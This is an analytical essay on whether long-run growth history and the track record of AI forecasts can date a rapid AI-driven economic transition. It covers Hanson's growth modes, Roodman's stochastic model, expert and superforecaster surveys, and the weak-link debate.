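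A fuller version of Kremer's model explains why the feedback weakened. Invention eventually becomes so fast that population can't keep up, so income per person rises, and richer people have fewer children. Kremer knew birth rates had fallen when he wrote this, so it is an explanation rather than a successful forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks the same change can reconcile 10,000 years of accelerating growth with 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies, because more output no longer produces more people. Acceleration would resume only if something else, such as AI, took over people's role in producing ideas.

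### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, divided two million years of world output into periods that each had their own steady growth rate. These are the results from the version of the model that he preferred:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Doublings of output it produced |
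|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The last row looks odd because output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the change from farming to industry is very gradual and was still only partly complete.

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Output under hunting doubled about 150 times as fast as that. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

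To estimate the date, he assumed that each mode produces a similar number of doublings before the next one takes over. Applying the figures for farming and hunting to industry gave 1976 and 1996, both already past. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067 and 2075, or 2120 if industry lasts as long as brain growth did. A simpler version of the model gave dates from 1963 to 2162 and doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

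Hanson's summary of these results also changed. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a new mode might come within about fifty years, with a doubling time of one month to four years. By December 2000, he had settled on the phrase "weakly suggests" for the claim that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days.

The data include only two economic transitions, to farming and to industry, which is a weak basis for predicting a third. If, for illustration, the number of doublings per mode follows a bell curve, and 8.9 and 7.6 are two random draws from it, the 90% range for a third draw runs from about 1 doubling to about 15. Industry had passed 9 by 2000, so the next mode could arrive immediately or after another six doublings, which would take about ninety years at 15 years per doubling. This range also assumes that the next transition will resemble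 the first two.

Hanson tested his method by checking what it would have forecast in 1900. The simpler version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that timing estimates seem less reliable than growth rate estimates. The test was easy, because industry was already well under way by 1900.

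The old and new modes were supposed to be equal in 2020, so output should have been growing then at the average of their two rates, or about 5.5% a year. But in Roodman's figures, it grew by about 3.5% a year in the 2010s.

On Hanson's account, there would also be little warning. A new growth mode should begin as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, but he notes that such parts are common and almost always slow down. In his example, the new mode adds less than 0.4% to the growth rate in 2040 and 6% in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

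### Roodman's feedback with random shocks

Roodman, who was working for Open Philanthropy, returned to the smooth feedback but added chance. In his model,

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s and B measure the feedback, and δ covers steady gains or losses from other causes. A plague or a lucky invention changes Y, and therefore changes all later growth as well.

He fitted this to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found that B was about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by nearly half. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories starting from 10,000 BC, and half of them reached infinite output by 1527. In a sample of twenty, one reached it by 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. If the model is even roughly right, luck could have moved the Industrial Revolution by thousands of years.

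In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers only uncertainty about the median, not the spread of simulated dates. Like von Foerster's margin, it also assumes that the model is correct. Within the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman also tested the model with hindcasts. If the model were right, actual output would fall anywhere among the simulated values, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been consistently low relative to them. The model therefore missed both the speed of the Industrial Revolution and the steadiness of growth after it, the two kinds of change that matter most for predicting another transition.

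Roodman's estimates imply that, without shocks, an economy as big as the world's in 2019 should have been growing by about 7% a year, twice the actual rate of 3.5%. Using the actual rate in the formula for the years left until the model's output becomes infinite, with B = 0.55, moves that date from the 2040s to about 2071.

Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output, which he doesn't expect to happen, as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth models imply, and that some factor the model leaves out will become important first. When he added natural resources that growth depletes to a related model without shocks, output shot upward and then collapsed. So a good fit to past growth can't show whether the next large change would be up or down.

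### How far the dates depend on the method

| Data and method | Date of infinity, or of the next mode |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson, the best feedback curve for output | 2004 |
| Hanson, growth modes | 1963 to 2162 |
| Roodman, output to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, output to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, the same with yearly data after 1950 | 2073 |
| Roodman, population only | 2175 |

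With data to 2000, Roodman's projected date for infinite output was 31 years away. With 19 more years of data, it was still 28 years away. We would expect the date to recede almost as fast as time passes if the feedback had weakened, as it did for population.

Very different curves can also describe much of the same history. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that researchers in this field, including Hanson, rarely measure how well their curves fit. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage, and that this amount has jumped only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for additive growth across countries and periods. An economy that starts at 100 units and adds 2 a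 year grows by 2% at first but by only 1% after fifty years. On this view, percentage growth slows until the next jump, and three past jumps are too few to predict when that will come.

In all these accounts, growth has sped up enormously. Early doublings of world output probably took thousands of years, and the latest took 19, from 2000 to 2019. This is a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent, but how good depends on whether one counts the time between transitions in years or in doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that farming and industry are the only transitions since 10,000 BC. Two in 12,000 years implies a chance of about 0.3% in any twenty years. If transitions instead depend on how much the economy has grown, as Hanson assumes, there has been about one for every eight doublings. The economy now doubles about every twenty years, so the chance over the next twenty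 is about 12%.

The second estimate is about forty times the first, and two transitions are too few to tell which way of counting is better. Both transitions took generations, so neither was rapid by the ten-year test. A forecaster who is 99% sure that growth will continue as normal until 2046 needs a reason to count in years rather than doublings. Expecting a transition by then requires evidence from outside this long record.

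## How forecasts of AI have fared so far

We cannot tell from the long record of growth when the next transition will happen, so anyone who expects AI to cause one by 2046 has to rely on forecasts of AI itself. People have made these forecasts since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show whether they were mostly too early or too late.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about the field, one of which is that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for that one. Of the 55 predictions for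 which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the expected death.

The other joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fits the data better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and Simon's twenty-year forecast also fits it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had read as "expert or not" actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Kurzweil and four others therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by researchers working on artificial general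 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Predictions did differ between groups, although 10 to 25 years remained a popular choice.

The research group AI Impacts later cut the 95 predictions to 65, removing duplicates, survey results and some predictions that the original researchers seemed to have collected in a biased way. In the resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 still put AI a similar number of years away. But most of them were made within twenty years of one another, which weakens the evidence that forecasters always put AI about that far off. People who volunteered public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because those with exciting views are keener to publish them.

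A forecast can keep receding and still be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will give it a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, and can consistently make the same forecast twenty years later if it hasn't arrived. But this forecast ignores any progress made in the meantime. The median predicted date in the dataset was 2030, so many of the predictions can't be checked yet. The receding dates suggest that predictors had little evidence to go on, but they don't show that the later predictions were wrong.

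### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid some of the bias of public statements. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI about as capable as people would arrive by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. It asks some of them when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do so for every occupation.

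| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

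The two columns contradict each other. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was at least 56 years later in every survey. Answers also depended on how researchers were asked for a probability. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 question about image recognition. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance of success said 2020, while those asked for the chance of success by 2026 said 50%.

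Most respondents had probably never thought the question through. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore advises against quoting one median year. Combining answers to both wordings of the question, it gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range describes what researchers said much better than a single year such as 2047.

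These forecasts did at least change with events. The predicted time until machines could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024, rather than staying the same, as in the old joke.

### Milestones, and a problem expected in 2054

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, some of which AI has now reached. In 2023, Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 milestones. The 2016 forecasts looked excellent, with six milestones arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later. The 2022 forecasts looked terrible, with nine milestones arriving early and none late. Researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three such early arrivals among 32 milestones.

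Some of those nine milestones had been reached before the survey. An AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but in 2022 researchers expected a program that good in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

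Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard or very hard problem, then picked a similar number six years later. Over those six years, the typical milestone's expected date slipped by three years. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky that the numbers they picked suited that period.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

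Researchers had expected to wait about thirty years, but they waited 21 months. An even chance of success by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, assuming a constant hazard rate. There was some warning in the last few months. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July.

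In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, to explain why some forecasts are so hard. They argued that people can often predict "grind", work that mainly needs time and money, but that insights are harder to predict. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to say when anyone will solve a major problem. This warning was sound, but it also applied to pessimists, since anyone who forecasts 2054 is also claiming to know roughly when an insight will come.

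Experts who gave probabilities a year later did better. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. But experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%, which score about 0.04 and 0.49 (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

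LEAP also shows how easily readers can mistake a survey answer for a probability. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario was the closest match to actual AI progress. Their answer, 23%, was worded so that it appeared to be the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also answer 23%. The organisers corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

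### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their AI forecasts. One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

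Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The five AI specialists who answered put it at 9% and 46%.

These answers were not very stable either. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, lower than the chance they had just given of Bostrom's announcement happening by 2050. The follow-up defined AGI more strictly, as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform society as deeply, which may explain part of the difference.

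Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither superforecasters nor specialists materially changed the other group's views through discussion, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. Epoch AI, a research group, graded survey predictions from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the respondents were recruited through a newsletter and social media.

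| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
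| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though one was too high. Annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a year, was nearly twice the forecast. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure, the highest multiple in the range many respondents used, would have given only about $19 billion.

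Forecasters also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened, so the Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' accuracy.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar mix of errors. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The errors showed no overall bias in either direction.

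During 2026, forecasts were mostly too low. Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared his own predictions and other people's with what had happened by October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
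| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

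Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The newsletter readers forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Much later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. These self-selected enthusiasts therefore beat a carefully chosen panel on this question, though a result on one question could easily be luck.

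Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A midpoint forecast is reasonable under uncertainty, but it misses by a lot whichever trend continues. He also thought about test scores in the wrong units. A score can't go above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-curve, and steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer instead of adding points. If the odds rise fivefold each year, for example, a score of 2% becomes 9%, then 34%, 72% and 93%. Someone who added another seven points after the second score would forecast 16% for the third year.

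### The pace of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project has graded the scenario several times, and its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress during 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on a software engineering test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's 85%.

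The 65% figure comes from averaging within each category of prediction first, then across categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because nearly half the predictions were about computing power. If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would have run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

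In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he checked. It is also unusual because it mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. The authors graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but they published their calculations and gave themselves a middling mark.

Their later forecasts are less reassuring about anyone's ability to date the next step, because they are among the most practised forecasters of AI and were still badly surprised by a development less than three months away. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used new estimates by METR, an independent evaluator, to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less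 than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

### Claims about jobs

Some well-known predictions about work have failed in the opposite direction. The AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It judged one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists, a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then.

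One success in five isn't a fair estimate of the general record, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims. The verdict on Altman's prediction also depends on what "join the workforce" means. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year, so people were clearly using it for work.

The replacement of workers by AI seems to have arrived late, but the share of tasks that people did with AI's help grew faster than most forecasters expected. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now.

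Even insiders can find it difficult to forecast what people will do with AI in the short term. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. In a breakdown of the earlier predictions, with half marks for partial successes, it scored 75% on what AI companies would do but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics, though those two categories had just four predictions each. Many of the failed predictions got the timing wrong, such as one from 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year.

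### From eighteen months to twenty years

These results are evidence that many people's dates for AI capabilities were too late. How far to move a twenty-year forecast is much less clear. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability after twenty years of steady progress, and the first 18 months bring three years' worth. If the extra progress was a one-off, the capability will arrive 18 months early. If the doubled pace continues, it will arrive ten years early. If the pace instead drops to half of what the forecaster expected, perhaps because companies can't keep increasing their spending on computers, it will arrive more than fifteen years late.

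So even the direction isn't guaranteed, although an earlier date is the natural guess unless there is a specific reason to expect a slowdown. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, but it also expects AI to speed up the research.

Another problem is that scoring long-range forecasts so soon mainly finds the ones that were too late. If an event forecast for 2046 has already happened, the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2046 has passed. In the 2022 survey, the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, no milestone could yet have missed its date. The nine early arrivals are still impressive because researchers had thought eight of them so unlikely. Todd's comparisons for 2025 and 2026 suffer less from this problem, since those forecasts were due or nearly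 due and could have turned out too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high.

The misses are also correlated. Models from a handful of companies produced nearly all these results, and a model that is unexpectedly good at mathematics is often good at programming too. Six forecasts that were too low may therefore reflect one surprise about the general rate of progress.

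Accurate short-range forecasts don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because people who disagree about the distant future can expect much the same over the next few years. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected this to take longer. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

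The forecasts failed in a way that matters over any time span, because events that people had given a few per cent chance kept happening. The best response is probably to give more weight to earlier dates for capabilities and to widen the range at both ends. Correcting only for the latest error would be risky. Simon's generation expected human-level machines far too soon, whereas researchers in 2024 thought AI would take much longer to produce great mathematics than it did. Anyone who had learned from Simon's error to add a few decades to every AI forecast would have placed the Navier–Stokes solution even further from 2026 than the 2024 researchers did.

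## Whether AI could cause a sudden economic shift

The fourth premise of the argument for distrust is that AI might cause a rapid economic transition within twenty years. For that to happen, capable machines would need some way to make the whole economy grow faster. AI could exceed every forecast of its mathematical ability without changing the economy's usual growth rate.

### Workers that money can buy

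Investment can add machines to an economy, but it does little to increase the number of people. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Firms could spend part of their output on AI workers, whose output would pay for more of them. Some of these AI workers could do research that made the rest more productive. This would restore the old feedback between population and ideas, with AI workers in place of people.

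Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe the process with two equations. The first gives output:

Y = AK^β

Here A is the level of technology, K is everything firms can accumulate by investing (including AI workers), and β measures how strongly output responds to K. The second gives the pace of invention:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is the amount of research, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

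λ/φ + β > 1

To see why, suppose output doubles, and investment and research double with it. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β. The extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ), by which point new ideas have become hard enough to find to offset the added effort. If the two exponents add up to more than 1, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling. If they add up to less than 1, growth fades unless something else, such as a growing population, sustains it.

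Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy. Capital earns roughly 40% of American income, which suggests a β of about 0.4 while people still do much of the work. λ/φ and β then add up to 0.72, so doubling investment and research would multiply output by only about 1.6. If AI could do all the work, β would be close to 1, because two copies of every factory, office and laboratory should produce about twice as much. The sum would then be 1.32, and the same doubling would multiply output by 2.5.

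Land and other inputs that investment can't expand would lower β. They would have to matter a lot to stop growth from accelerating, since β would have to fall to 0.68. But this is a large extrapolation, because nobody has observed an economy in which investment can buy labour.

AI workers could also speed up growth without any new ideas, if they were cheap enough. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

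cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimated that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which is possible, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Computing gets cheaper over time, so the condition should become easier to meet, although the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

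Researchers usually call growth "explosive" if it exceeds 30% a year, a rate that doubles output in under three years. A rapid economic transition requires much less. By the test that South Korea passed and Britain failed, a rise of two percentage points in annual growth is enough if it happens quickly and lasts.

### From equations to probabilities

A model in which growth can explode doesn't show how likely an explosion is. Erdil and Besiroglu write that Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report, tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Their own estimate is about 50% if AI can do most or all work this century.

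Their figure may look low, because they considered nine objections and judged each of them unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But several unlikely obstacles can add up to a likely one. Nine independent obstacles with a 7.5% chance each would be enough to prevent it about half the time. (Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles tend to occur together, which makes the combined chance of being blocked lower than this method gives.)

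Newer models focus on AI that speeds up AI research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that progress in one kind of research can help others and that higher output funds more research of every kind. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years.

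Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that three kinds of feedback in AI progress could sustain acceleration: about 50% for better software by itself, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. It estimates that this would require each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback from better AI to faster AI research is therefore too weak for now, but it has been getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation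 and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first paper covers what would happen if AI did all software research, while the second estimates how much AI contributes today. Basil Halperin is an author of both.

Even full automation of AI research might not cause a sudden economic shift if AI models became more capable but no cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares cheaper models to population growth, because they let the same computers run more automated researchers. In this kind of economic model, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential progress, since ideas keep getting harder to find.

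Faster AI research could also leave most of the economy unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" skill at improving AI from "broad" skill at other valuable work, and one could advance without the other. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. A sudden jump in progress inside AI companies is therefore weaker evidence of a coming economic transition than machines that can build and run factories would be.

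### Weak links

The history of computing is a reason to doubt that a large technical advance will speed up the whole economy. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives the example that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person still kept growing by about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

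In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains this with "weak links", the slow tasks that limit the output of a whole process. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the effect. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

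(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more output from one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. The closer σ is to 1, the less a few slow tasks limit total output.

| What AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
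| Software (2% of the economy) | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one third) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, at which infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work raises output by only 19% (18% in their draft). Spread over ten years, this would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate. But the result depends heavily on σ. Studies that Erdil and Besiroglu cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, although substituting one task for another may be harder.

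The 19% figure also leaves out what displaced workers do next. In a similar calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu, all the labour and equipment that AI frees up moves into the remaining tasks. With the same σ and one third of the economy automated, output rises by about 78%. This figure is probably too optimistic for a sudden change, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but over a decade or two many people could retrain or enter different occupations.

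Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that weak links would delay fast growth but not prevent it, because automating the last few tasks has the largest effect. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI takes over another 2% of all tasks each year and does them infinitely well, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Output grows by about 4% in the first year, 9% in the year after half the tasks have been automated, and 44% in the year when automation goes from 88% to 90%. Steady automation could therefore look unimpressive for decades and then transform the economy quite suddenly. This requires AI to keep advancing into the hardest tasks, the assumption that believers in weak links doubt most.

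Jones and Tonetti simulated both possibilities, using σ = 0.3 and the history of American automation. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

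In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual rate, so it describes an economy that has already changed.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even the fast simulation too slow. In the version he responds to, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the wider dispute largely to economists seeing weak links as serious limits on growth.

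Part of Jones and Tonetti's own evidence supports the optimists. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since then. Most of the gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Two percent growth therefore depended on automation, and much faster automation could change that rate.

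### Small estimates and slow adoption

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower estimate in 2024 by looking at tasks that AI could soon do profitably. He multiplied the share of tasks affected by the average saving on each. With round numbers close to his, AI affects 5% of tasks and saves 14% on each, so productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%, over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

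Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. That is ten times his estimate, but still far from a rapid transition. Neither estimate could have shown explosive growth, because the method uses a fixed list of tasks and leaves out AI's effect on research. The method is reasonable if AI stays roughly as capable as it was when the estimates were made, but AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

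The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for slow change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from turning them into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Even if invention is fast, firms still have to reorganise work, and regulators and customers have to trust the result. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and radiology fits their account well.

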